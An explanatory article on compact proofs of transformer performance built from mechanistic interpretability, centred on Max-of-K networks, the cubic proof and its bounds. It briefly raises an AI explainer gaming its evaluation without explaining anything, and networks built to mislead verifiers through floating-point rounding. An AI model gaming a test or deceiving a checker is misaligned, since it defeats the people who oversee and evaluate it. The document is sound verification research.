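# Compact proofs of neural network performance from mechanistic interpretability

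## What a compact proof is and the background it needs

A compact proof is a mathematical proof that a particular trained neural network achieves at least a given level of performance, such as 95% accuracy. Checking the proof takes far less computation than running the network on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They asked whether knowing how a network works can let someone prove how well it works without trying every input.

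Trying every input is sometimes feasible. A network meant to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Jason Gross told Daniel Filan in the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that a computer can try them all in a minute or a minute and a half. Each additional number multiplies the work by 64, so with twenty numbers there would be 64²⁰ inputs, more than 10³⁶, which is too many for any computer to try. For a language model, whose vocabulary may contain 50,000 words and word pieces, each additional word or word piece in the input multiplies the work by 50,000.

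In practice, people test a network on a random sample of inputs. This takes little compute and gives a good estimate of average accuracy, but the sample can miss a small set of inputs on which the network fails badly. A proof has to account for those inputs too.

### Networks and transformers

A neural network is a function made up of many simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, so they depend on the input. A network that chooses among options ends by computing a number called a logit for each one, and its answer is the option with the largest logit.

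Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network runs by studying its weights and activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with behavioural study, which looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation.

The transformer is the type of network used in today's language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or, in the example above, whole numbers. The transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the sequence, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one position to another. The layers between them, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), apply a nonlinear function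 to the vector at each position separately.

MLPs are hard to interpret. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied small transformers with only attention layers, partly because they had had much less success in understanding MLPs. Gross and colleagues used one of the simplest transformers for their first proofs, with one layer, one attention unit (a "head") and no MLP.

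### Three paths through one attention layer

Such a network works in three steps. Its vocabulary has size *v*, its sequence has length *k* and its vectors have length *d*. In the example, *v* is 64 and *k* is 4, and Gross and colleagues set *d* to 32.

The embedding turns tokens into vectors. A matrix *E* has one row of *d* numbers for each token, and a matrix *P* has one for each position. The network adds each input token's row of *E* to its position's row of *P*. The resulting *k* vectors are the rows of a matrix *h*. Its last row is written *h*<sub>q</sub> because the network gives its answer at the last position, called the "query" position.

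The attention head then computes a score for every position. It multiplies the query vector by a matrix *Q* and that position's vector by a matrix *K*, takes the dot product of the results and divides by √*d*. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which yields positive weights that sum to one. A position that scores 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight. Researchers say the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. The head multiplies every vector by two more matrices, *V* and *O*, averages the results with these weights, and adds the average to the residual stream at the last position.

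Last comes the unembedding, a matrix *U* that turns the final vector into *v* logits. The whole network fits on one line:

$$\text{logits} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_q\,Q K^{T} h^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\cdot h\,V O U \;+\; h_q\,U$$

Elhage and colleagues obtained this form by multiplying out the layers, which turns the network into a sum of paths from the input tokens to the logits. The expression inside the softmax is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The factor *hVOU* is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies to the output from the positions it attends to. The last term, *h*<sub>q</sub>*U*, is the direct path, which is the final token's contribution that bypasses the attention head. A network could find the largest of several numbers with a QK circuit that gives larger numbers higher scores and an OV circuit that copies whatever the head attends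 to, and the trained networks do roughly this.

This form is useful for a proof because it replaces sequences with pairs of tokens. If we ignore the position vectors, the QK circuit is a table with *v* rows and *v* columns that gives a score for each pair of query token and attended token. The OV circuit is another table of the same size, which lists how much each attended token raises or lowers each logit, and the direct path is a third. In the example, each table has 4,096 entries, while there are 16.8 million possible sequences. Softmax is the only nonlinear step. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the logits are a linear function of the tokens once the attention weights are frozen.

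They also warn against mistaking this for complete understanding. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single such table has about 2.5 billion entries. Each entry has a plain meaning, but the table is too large for anyone to grasp as a whole or to check without a lot of computation, so the tables themselves have to be made smaller.

### Rank, singular values and ablation

The tool for that comes from linear algebra. Suppose a tiny QK circuit has two tokens, with query tokens as rows and attended tokens as columns:

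$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two rows are identical, so the score depends only on the attended token. The matrix equals one column times one row, so its rank is one. In general, the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such products that add up to it. A 64-by-64 matrix of rank one can be written down with 128 numbers, while one without such structure needs 4,096.

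The matrices in trained networks are never this simple. Changing the lower right entry from 2 to 2.1 raises the rank to two, even though the matrix has barely changed. Singular values measure how close it still is to rank one. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of column-times-row products, each with a size called its singular value, ordered from largest to smallest. For the altered matrix, the singular values are about 3.23 and 0.03. Dropping the smaller product leaves a low-rank approximation, and its singular value bounds the error, so for any input vector of length one, the approximate result is off by at most 0.03. The decomposition is useful in a proof because it provides this numerical bound. The main difficulty of the approach became computing such bounds with little computation and keeping them from accumulating when several matrices are applied in sequence.

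Interpretability researchers usually check their claims by experiment rather than by proof. In an ablation, they take the parts of a network they believe are unimportant, overwrite them with zeros, average values or values from another input, and measure performance again. If performance does not fall much, this is evidence that those parts did not matter on the inputs they tried. A proof has to assume the worst values those parts could take, on all inputs.

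### What verification did before

People had proved properties of neural networks well before 2024. A verification problem is usually defined as a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs (for example, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, 2025). The task is to determine whether every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. For image classifiers, the property researchers have studied most is local robustness, which means that if the network classifies a given picture correctly, it gives the same answer for every picture that differs from it by only a small change in the pixels.

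Gross summarized the earlier techniques to Filan as interval propagation and case analysis. Interval propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If two activations each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the method carries that range on to the next layer. The resulting range is always valid but often loose. If the two activations are copies of each other, their difference is exactly zero, but the method doesn't keep that connection and still returns the full range. Case analysis recovers some precision. The ReLU, a common nonlinear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a verifier can treat positive and negative inputs as separate cases, in each of which the unit is linear. However, every split can double the number of cases.

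Current tools refine this pair. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the organisers' report on the field's annual competition, observed that the best entries seemed to converge on propagating linear bounds, a more precise relative of intervals, together with branch-and-bound, a systematic way to split cases and discard those already settled. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the same two methods. Their example of a single problem consists of an image of a handwritten digit, a limit on how far the pixels may change, and a time limit. They still call neural network verification an open problem.

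These tools are used on far larger networks than anyone has covered with a compact proof. One of the competition's benchmarks uses an image classifier with 138 million weights. But the properties they prove are usually narrower. A proof of local robustness covers only small changes to one picture and doesn't establish how the network handles other pictures. Some competition problems are broader, such as whether a network that controls a simulated quadrotor keeps it stable throughout a region of states. Still, Gross and colleagues are right that most of this work starts from a network's architecture, the general design it shares with many other networks, and makes no use of the algorithm the network has learned. Theorists have also proved PAC-Bayes bounds on performance over all inputs, but these tend to be statistical and concern the outcome of a training procedure.

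Gross and colleagues wanted to bound the performance of one trained network over its whole input distribution, meaning all the inputs it may meet, weighted by how likely each is. Like the older techniques, their proofs divide inputs into cases and take the worst outcome in each, but they choose the cases using knowledge of how the network works. Someone who knows that a network attends to the largest number in a sequence and copies it can put a vast number of sequences into one case, because their differences barely affect the answer.

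### Where the method came from and what it is for

During his doctorate, Gross was on the team that verified the encryption code that secures web connections, and he helps develop Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. He led the project with Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and five other authors. The paper came out in June 2024, and Gross and colleagues presented it later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

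The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety, funded the project. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published with the paper, explains why. If researchers understood a network deeply enough, they could hope to verify that it would not behave dangerously in situations no one foresaw. ARC did not expect such guarantees to work for large networks, but valued the project as a starting point for alternatives.

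One purpose of a compact proof is therefore to provide a guarantee. Filan worried that a bound on average accuracy would do little to reassure someone who fears rare disasters. Gross answered that the proofs already bound the worst outcome in each case, so the same strategy works however much weight one gives the dangerous cases. He conceded that the bounds might then get much worse.

The other purpose is to measure understanding. If only someone who understands a network can write a short proof with a good bound, then the proof's length and the bound's quality together measure how good the underlying explanation is. Gross had in mind AI systems that explain other networks automatically. If developers reward such a system for good explanations, it may learn to satisfy the test without explaining anything. In the slides for a February 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*,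 Gross pointed out that a complete record of the network's computation on every relevant input would get a perfect score on existing tests, because they measure only how closely an explanation matches the network. Such a record would be useless for many purposes, and a test that also counted length would give it a lower score.

When Filan asked Gross which purpose he was after, Gross said the project began as a search for guarantees and "sort of morphed" into a measure of understanding. He explained that proofs about networks are very hard to get, whereas interpretability researchers can use the lessons immediately. One lesson he gave is that the nonlinear parts of a network seem to be the hardest to compress, which shows researchers what they understand least. The slides from 2024 suggest that the emphasis shifted gradually. The February slides have guarantees in the title, but their subtitle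 already presents proof size as a metric. The October talk slides from the Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) have the subtitle "Measuring Quality of Understanding with a Compression-Based Metric", and list guarantees as the last of three reasons to care. Researchers have not dropped the older aim, though. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, still classes compact proofs as an approach to formal verification.

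Using a proof as a guarantee and using it to compare explanations call for different results. A proof that a network is right at least 30% of the time is no use as a guarantee. But if a proof of the same length, based on a rival explanation of the same network, proves only 10%, that is a reason to prefer the explanation that yields 30%.

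## Stating the claim and measuring the proof

A claim about performance has to become an inequality before anyone can prove it. Gross and colleagues use one template for all their theorems. *M* is the network, *D* is a probability distribution over inputs *t* and their correct labels *l*, and *f* is a function that scores the network's output against the label. The theorem states that the average score, written *s̄*, is at least some number *b*:

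$$\bar{s} = \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\big[f(l, M(t))\big] \;\ge\; b$$

For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, *D* gives all 16.8 million possible sequences equal probability, the label is the largest number, and *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is then the accuracy, so *b* = 0.95 means the network answers at least 95% of the sequences correctly.

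The template also fits other scores. Gross and colleagues explain how to adapt their proofs to log-loss, which penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* considers a language model's loss on a fixed dataset instead of on all possible texts. Its theorem gives an upper bound because a low loss is good. The template requires a formula for what counts as a good answer. This formula is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for much of what people want from a language model.

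### A program and an argument about it

Each proof has two parts. *C* is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. *Q* is a mathematical argument that this number never overstates the score of any network *M′* with the same architecture:

$$C(M') \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\big[f(l, M'(t))\big] \quad \text{for every } M'$$

Running *C* on the weights of the actual network gives *b*. The full proof is *Q* together with the record of that run.

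A program like *C* is a verifier. Its author uses an explanation of the network to decide what *C* should compute, but *Q* does not depend on that explanation being true. Suppose someone writes *C* for networks that attend to the largest number, then runs it on a network that attends to the smallest. *C* computes from the weights that the largest number receives almost no attention, so it returns a very low bound, perhaps zero, which is still true. A wrong explanation therefore makes the bound worse but never false. (In later work the explanation became a separate input to the verifier, and the bound holds even if that input is wrong.) Because *Q* does not depend on the explanation, the same argument also applies to many networks. Gross and colleagues wrote *Q* once for each proof strategy and ran the matching *C* on 151 networks, which they had trained from different random starting points.

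The simplest *C* runs the network on every sequence and returns the fraction it gets right. In the Topos Institute slides this takes five lines of code, and the result for one network is 0.9973. Here *Q* is trivial, since the output of *C* is the accuracy by definition.

### Length is the cost of checking

Any reasonable *Q* is much shorter than even the list of a network's weights, so Gross and colleagues take the length of the proof to be the length of the record of running *C*. They report it both as a formula for how it grows with the network and its input and as a count of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). For the brute-force proof, the length is proportional to *v*<sup>*k*+1</sup>*kd*, because there are *v*<sup>*k*</sup> sequences and each run takes roughly *vkd* operations. They estimate about 2⁴⁷ operations for four numbers and 2¹⁴⁸ for twenty. The second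 figure is about 2⁷⁰ times the number of operations used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

These counts include the work of checking a proof but not the work of finding it. For example, the equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 proves that 8,051 is not prime. A reader can check it with one multiplication, however long the search for the factors took. Gross and colleagues treat the singular value decomposition the same way, counting only the work of confirming that the pieces multiply back to the original matrix and that the directions are perpendicular and of length one. Gross told Filan that the counts also exclude the time someone spends studying the network and the computation used to train a second network to help explain the first.

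A compact proof saves computation for whoever checks it, but not necessarily overall. In Gross's plan for language models, finding the proof includes running the model on the whole dataset and recording its activations, which already takes as much computation as brute force.

### Tightness and the line to beat

Tightness is the ratio *b*/*s̄*. If a network's true accuracy is 99.9% and the proof establishes 95%, the tightness is about 0.951. Computing this ratio exactly requires running the network on every input to find its true accuracy. For sequences of five or more numbers, Gross and colleagues estimated the true accuracy from a weighted random sample. The tightness in those experiments is therefore a statistical estimate, although *b* is still proved.

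Two proofs require no understanding of the network. The trivial proof is that accuracy cannot be below 0%, which takes no computation and gives no information about the network. The brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Gross pointed out to Filan that a straight line connects the two when proven accuracy is plotted against computation. For example, running the network on half the inputs and assuming it fails on the rest proves an accuracy of about 50%. This works even if the network is imperfect, because the prover can choose inputs that the network gets right, and the computation used to find them doesn't count toward the proof. The line then rises steadily until it reaches the true accuracy.

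With four numbers, proving 50% accuracy this way takes 8.4 million runs. With twenty, a trillion correct answers would prove a lower bound on accuracy of less than 10⁻²⁴. Gross and colleagues hypothesized that understanding a network would let them write proofs that give a better bound for the same amount of checking.

### Proof as worst-case ablation

An example with made-up figures shows how *C* can cover inputs it never runs. Suppose the explanation of the four-number network is that its attention head copies the largest number and its direct path does nothing important. For all sequences whose largest number is 50, *C* computes from the weights that the head puts the logit for 50 at least 12 above every other logit. It also computes that the direct path can reduce this lead by at most 3, whatever the final number is. The lead is therefore at least 9, so *C* counts all these sequences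 as correct.

In another case the head's lead might be only 2. *C* then has not ruled out that the direct path reverses the answer, so it counts every sequence in that case as wrong, even if the network answers nearly all of them correctly.

The proof sets the direct path to the value that does the most harm, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. An ordinary ablation would set the path to zero or to its average. In Filan's interview, Gross uses an analogy to show how much more a pessimal ablation demands. To explain how a person grows, one would have to describe the processes of growth and also show that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could stop them.

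*C* usually saves more work by taking the worst value of each part separately. The final number that lowers the score most through the direct path may not be the one that draws the most attention away from the largest number, so the combination *C* tests may not match any real sequence. Gross and colleagues call these combinations relaxed inputs. *Q* has to show that every real input scores at least as well as some relaxed input that stands for it, and that testing a few extreme relaxed inputs is enough to cover the others. The bound is still valid, but it is lower than if *C* tested only real sequences. This is the main reason ARC doubts proofs for large networks. A proof must allow for every way the parts might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question.

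### What a computer has checked

No proof assistant, such as Coq, has checked every step of these proofs. Gross told Filan that the general arguments are on paper and that the programs are ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. Both could go into a proof assistant, he said, but for now a mistake in the argument or a bug in the code could make a bound false.

Rounding error also leaves a gap, because *Q* is about real numbers, whereas the network and *C* use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 0 at this precision. Gross and colleagues say that closing the gap requires a bound *ε* on the rounding error in *C*'s result and a bound *ε′* on the difference between the network's score in exact arithmetic and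 its score as it runs on the computer. The guarantee is then *b* − *ε* − *ε′*. They expected existing methods to supply both bounds and left the work for later.

How much rounding error matters depends on who trained the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that refute a verifier's robustness claims because of rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified robustness checker that does its own calculations in exact arithmetic. He searched for pairs of images that would refute its certificates for three ordinarily trained image classifiers at the usual perturbation sizes, and found none. He then altered the network that reads handwritten digits by adding a million to every unit of its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect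 in the next layer. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but rounding errors in its output grew about a millionfold. The checker still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false.

Gross and colleagues' bounds are probably very nearly right despite ignoring rounding, because they trained their own networks and rounding can change an answer only where the two leading logits are almost tied. Ignoring rounding would be serious for a network from someone with a reason to deceive the checker. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and these networks misled every verifier the team tested.

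Newer tools make fuller checking more practical. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework inside the proof assistant Lean in which the network that runs and the network in the theorem share one definition, although Lean has not verified the fast routines for graphics processors. Murray checked his theory in Rocq (formerly Coq), using AI tools to write the formal proofs while he audited the definitions and the statements of the main theorems. The program he runs is still unverified Python.

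### Why not just test a random sample?

Filan raised the usual alternative, which is to test the network on a random sample. Suppose it answers 10,000 random sequences correctly. If its error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>, which falls to 1% when *p* is about 0.046%, so we can be 99% confident that the error rate is below about 0.05%. The calculation is the same for sequences of twenty numbers as for sequences of four. The networks that Gross and colleagues trained are right 99.92% of the time on average, so a real sample would probably contain about eight mistakes. We could then say with the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.2%.

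No compact proof of these networks comes close to that. The best bound that Gross and colleagues proved without running every input averages about 95%. The part of the objection about computation is weaker, at least here, because by their own operation counts that proof takes less computation to check than 10,000 runs of the network. But sampling is the better choice for anyone who only wants to know the average accuracy.

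Gross gave Filan two main reasons to want a proof rather than an estimate from random samples. The first is that sampling can miss rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a million, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of containing a failure. The second is that proofs can be used to grade explanations. OpenAI had used one language model to label the neurons of another, and Gross asked how far anyone could trust the labels. Sampling the network's answers can't settle that, because it can be done without explaining how the network works. He also finds proofs easier to work with, because combining several random estimates requires asking whether they are independent. A valid proof also leaves no chance that the result came from a lucky sample.

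Filan's worry about rare disasters limits the argument from edge cases. A proof that the four-number network is 99.9% accurate would still allow nearly 16,800 wrong answers, and those could be the ones that matter most. The proof covers these inputs only by counting them as possible failures.

The bounds on individual cases are more useful here than the average. When *C* certifies a case in one of these accuracy proofs, the network makes no mistakes on any input in that case. If all the dangerous inputs lie in certified cases, the proof rules out failure on them, which no random sample could do.

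### Giving some cases more weight

The same proof strategy works for other distributions because of how Gross and colleagues divided their programs. One routine bounds the score *b<sub>i</sub>* in each case and another combines the results, using the probability *w<sub>i</sub>* of each case:

$$b = \sum_i w_i\, b_i$$

Changing the weights doesn't change the rest of the proof, but it can make the bound much looser. Suppose *C* certifies cases that contain 90% of the sequences but not the other 10%. With equal weight on every sequence, the bound is 90%. If the uncertified sequences are the dangerous ones and receive half the total weight, the bound drops to 50%, and if they receive all the weight, it drops to zero. Splitting the weak cases more finely may recover the loss, but it makes the proof longer.

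The four-number networks have a natural weak spot of this kind for numbers up to about 6, where attending to a number does not reliably raise that number's own logit the most. Only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such small numbers, so these sequences hardly affect the average, but a user who cared mainly about them could get a far worse bound.

Filan asked whether reweighting was possible only because the task was simple. Gross thought the method was general, because nearly every proof about a network begins by dividing the inputs into cases. The user still has to know which inputs to worry about. If nobody knows, the only safe bound is the lowest *b<sub>i</sub>* of any case, which holds for every distribution. For an accuracy proof, that bound is zero if any case is uncertified.

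## Reading a small transformer and writing the first short proof

Gross and colleagues call the task of finding the largest of K numbers Max-of-K. Their main experiment uses K = 4 because that is the longest sequence for which they could run the brute-force proof. Running it gave them the exact accuracy to compare every shorter proof against. They chose a simple task because any verification project takes a lot of work to set up, and they first wanted to know whether a proof about a trained transformer could beat brute force.

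Gross and colleagues trained each of the 151 networks on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible ones. Training took under an hour on an ordinary processor. They also trained networks for K = 5, 10 and 20. They worked out the algorithm by examining one of the four-number networks and then measured the same quantities in all 151, so most of the figures below are averages.

### Five tables

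The account of the three paths through the network left out the position vectors, but a proof has to include them. Gross and colleagues split each position's vector into the average over all positions and a remainder. They add the average to every token's embedding, so only the remainder depends on the token's position. Because the query token is always last, they add the last position's full vector to its embedding instead of just the average.

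With *q* for the last number, *t<sub>i</sub>* for the number at position *i* and *α<sub>i</sub>* for the attention that position *i* receives, the logit for answer *j* becomes

$$\text{logit}_j = \sum_i \alpha_i\big(\text{EVOU}_{t_i,j} + \text{PVOU}_{i,j}\big) + \text{EU}_{q,j}, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{EQKE}_{q,t_i} + \text{EQKP}_{q,i}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The five names spell out which matrices one multiplies to get each table.

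| Table | Size | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|
| EQKE | 64 × 64 | the score that a query token gives to an attended token |
| EQKP | 64 × 4 | the change in that score due to position |
| EVOU | 64 × 64 | the effect of an attended token on a logit |
| PVOU | 4 × 64 | the effect of an attended position on a logit |
| EU | 64 × 64 | the effect of the query token on a logit through the direct path |

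This is an exact rewriting of the network, with no approximation, and the tables have 12,800 entries in total.

### What the tables show

The main score table, EQKE, is very close to rank one. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13. The component for the largest singular value is a column times a row. The column has one entry for each query token, all close to 1/8, so the scores hardly depend on which number comes last. The row has one entry for each attended token, and these rise steadily from 0 to 63, so larger numbers get higher scores.

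After division by √*d*, the score rises by 1.236 on average when the attended number rises by 1. The singular value roughly accounts for this. If the 64 entries of a unit-length row rise in equal steps and are centred on zero, each step is about 0.0068. Multiplying this step by the singular value of 7,800 and by 1/8, then dividing by √32, gives about 1.2.

After softmax, each number gets about *e*<sup>1.236</sup> ≈ 3.44 times the attention of the number just below it, and more than 200,000 times the attention of a number ten below it. Gross told Filan that he thought replacing the whole table with its rank-one part improved the network's performance.

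The head then copies the token it attends to. In nearly every row of EVOU, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so attending to 40 raises the logit for 40 more than any other logit. The exceptions are the numbers up to about 6, the weak spot described earlier. The off-diagonal entries are on average 21.68 lower than the diagonal one.

Position and the direct path have much smaller effects. The position entries in the scores average 0.31, a quarter of the effect of one step in size, and Gross and colleagues confirmed that they matter little by setting them to zero. Position also has a negligible effect on the logits. The direct path's entries average 2.54 in size. In the network the researchers examined most closely, the direct path mainly adds a slight preference for large numbers, which are more often the right answer, and a weaker one for the query token itself.

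### A close call

These averages settle most sequences easily, but some are close. Take 39, 39, 39, 40. The 40 gets 3.44 times the attention of each 39, so its share is 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or about 53%, and the three 39s together get 47%. Attending to 40 puts the logit for 40 about 21.7 above the logit for 39, and attending to 39 does the reverse. The lead of the right answer is therefore

$$21.7 \times (0.534 - 0.466) \approx 1.5$$

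If we replace the 39s with 38s, the 40 gets about 80% of the attention and its lead over 38 grows to about 13. The hard sequences are those with a single copy of the largest number and several copies of a slightly smaller one.

On the averages alone, the network narrowly gets 39, 39, 39, 40 right. The 40 needs a score advantage of at least ln 3 ≈ 1.10 to outweigh three 39s, and it has 1.24. A position effect of 0.14 against the 40 would cancel this margin, and the average position entry is more than twice that. The direct path could also outweigh a lead of 1.5. Whether a particular network gets this sequence right therefore depends on the exact entries of its tables, and a proof has to use those entries to count the sequence as correct.

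### Choosing the cases

Gross told Filan that he looked for proofs by first fixing a length. For example, he might let the length grow with the cube of the vocabulary size *v* but no faster. This limited how many cases he could split the inputs into, and he tried to capture as much of the network's behaviour as he could within that limit. For a vocabulary of 64, the cube is 262,144, which is enough cases to distinguish sequences by three numbers but not by four.

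Gross and colleagues used two of the three for the largest and last numbers, and the third for one other number in the sequence. They call a sequence pure if it contains only these three numbers. For example, the sequence 40, 7, 7, 12 is pure, but 40, 7, 30, 12 is not. The central step of the proof shows that if the network is right on both 40, 7, 7, 12 and 40, 30, 30, 12, it is also right on the mixed sequence 40, 7, 30, 12.

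A simpler argument gives a bound of 0%. It assumes that the head attends only to the most harmful number. This worst case is safe to assume because the head's output is a weighted average, which is never worse than its worst term. But a head that puts no attention on the largest number will usually give the wrong answer. The assumption is far too pessimistic, because softmax always gives the largest number some attention, and the other scores determine how much.

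### Why the pure sequences are enough

The better argument keeps the softmax. Fix the largest number, the last number and one wrong answer. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the score of position *i*, and let *u*(*t*) be the lead that the right answer would have over the wrong one if the head attended only to the number *t*. Let *r* be the lead that comes from elsewhere, mainly the direct path. The total lead is

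$$\frac{\sum_i e^{a_i}\,u(t_i)}{\sum_i e^{a_i}} + r$$

The right answer beats the wrong one when this is above zero. The denominator is always positive, so we can multiply by it without changing the sign. The condition becomes

$$\sum_i e^{a_i}\big(u(t_i) + r\big) > 0$$

Now each position contributes a separate term that depends only on the number there, apart from a positive factor for the position. In 40, 7, 30, 12, the two middle positions contribute one term for 7 and one for 30. In the pure sequences, they contribute two terms for 7 or two for 30. The mixed total cannot be lower than the lower of the two pure totals, so if both pure totals are positive, the mixed one is too. The same reasoning applies to every wrong answer and any number of mixed positions.

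Gross and colleagues prove the general result by changing two positions at a time. They show that if the two positions hold different numbers *x* and *y*, the head's contribution to the lead lies between its values for two copies of *x* and for two copies of *y*. They call this property convexity, meaning that the worst case is always at an extreme, so a program only has to check the extremes.

### Order, wrong answers and lookup tables

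The order of the numbers still matters slightly, because position affects both the scores and the logits. For the scores, Gross and colleagues rank the positions by how much attention they attract. They prove that in the worst arrangement of a pure sequence, the copies of the third number are adjacent in this ranking. The program therefore tries only two arrangements, one with the copies in the highest-ranked positions and one with them in the lowest-ranked. These two cover every arrangement of a pure sequence, of which there can be as many as 92,378 when the sequence has twenty numbers.

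The program always uses the worst position when it accounts for the effect of position on the logits. This creates relaxed inputs of the kind described earlier and is one reason the bound is loose.

The program also has to compare the right answer with 63 wrong ones. Doing so separately in every case would multiply the computation by about 64 again. Instead, the program finds in advance the wrong answer that scores highest relative to the right one, once for each pair of largest and last number in the direct path, and once for each pair of largest and attended number in the head. It then adds up these worst-case values even if they belong to different wrong answers, which introduces a second source of slack.

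Most of the remaining work is looking up stored results. The program computes the five tables once and saves every intermediate value that more than one case uses. For each case, it then computes little more than a softmax over K numbers and a weighted sum. The total amount of computation grows as *v*³*k*², which is why Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

### Counting the certified sequences

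The program goes through every choice of largest number, last number and third number, and every possible count *c* of positions before the last that hold something smaller than the largest. For K = 4 this makes 178,816 cases, about one for every 94 sequences. For each largest number, last number and *c* above zero, the program counts how many choices of the third number pass the test. If *n* choices pass, it certifies

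$$\binom{K-1}{c}\,n^{c}$$

sequences, because there are that many ways to choose the *c* positions and fill each with a number that passed.

Suppose 40 is the largest number and comes last, with three smaller numbers before it. There are 40³ = 64,000 such sequences, and the program tests 40 pure ones. If the test fails for 39 and succeeds for all the others, the program certifies 39³ = 59,319 sequences. It counts the other 4,681 as wrong because they contain at least one 39. One of these is 5, 12, 39, 40, which the network very probably gets right, since a single 39 receives less than a quarter of the attention.

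### Results for four and for twenty numbers

The cubic proof establishes that the 151 four-number networks have an average accuracy of at least 95.31%. Checking it takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, about four million times fewer than the 2⁴⁷ needed for brute force. Proving the same bound by running the network on individual sequences would take about 16 million runs.

| K | Numbers | Average accuracy | Proved bound | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic proof |
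|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0–63 | 99.92% | 95.31% | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ |
| 5 | 0–63 | 99.90% | 94.1% | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ |
| 10 | 0–63 | 99.88% | 91.4% | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ |
| 10 | 0–127 | 99.72% | 88.2% | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ |
| 20 | 0–63 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ |

These figures are from the final version of the paper. The first version, published in June 2024, gave a bound of 98.45% for K = 4 and a brute-force complexity of 2⁴⁰.

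The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows quickly with sequence length. Going from four numbers to twenty multiplies the computation for brute force by 2¹⁰¹ and for the cubic proof by about 16. For twenty numbers the program has only about 1.6 million cases to check. Gross and colleagues report that the proofs for longer sequences ran in under two minutes. The cubic proof grows faster with vocabulary size than with sequence length. Doubling the vocabulary at K = 10 makes it about eight times as long, as expected from the cube.

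The bound is still well below the true accuracy. For K = 4, a bound of 95.31% leaves about 787,000 sequences uncertified, while an average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. The gap is wider for K = 20, probably in large part because of the counting rule. Suppose the last number is 60 and the nineteen before it are smaller. If the test fails only for 59, the program certifies (59/60)¹⁹ of these sequences, or about 73%. With four numbers, the same failure would leave 95% certified.

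These failures are also more likely in long sequences. To outweigh nineteen copies of the number just below it, the largest number needs a score advantage of ln 19 ≈ 2.9 instead of 1.1. Random sequences almost never contain nineteen copies of one number, so a network can fail on sequences that do and still be very accurate. But the proof tests exactly these sequences, and when one fails, it counts as failures all sequences in the same group that contain the offending number.

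### How little the proof needs to know

Gross told Filan that this first step down from brute force needs only one insight, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token. That token is the largest number, and the proof can treat everything else as error. The proof doesn't use the singular values or the steady rise in attention with size. The program reads the exact score for every pair of tokens from the table, so it would work just as well if the scores rose unevenly.

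One could argue that the proof needs even less knowledge of the network than Gross suggests. The convexity argument holds for any network with this architecture, whatever algorithm it has learned. Facts about the trained networks matter mainly where the program makes simplifications that loosen the bound. It assumes the worst position and combines different wrong answers. The first loosens the bound only slightly because these networks nearly ignore position, and the second because copying outweighs the other effects. On a network that relied heavily on position, the same program would return a much lower bound. So the cubic proof shows that a short argument can replace an enormous computation, but it is weaker evidence that such an argument requires detailed knowledge of what a network has learned.

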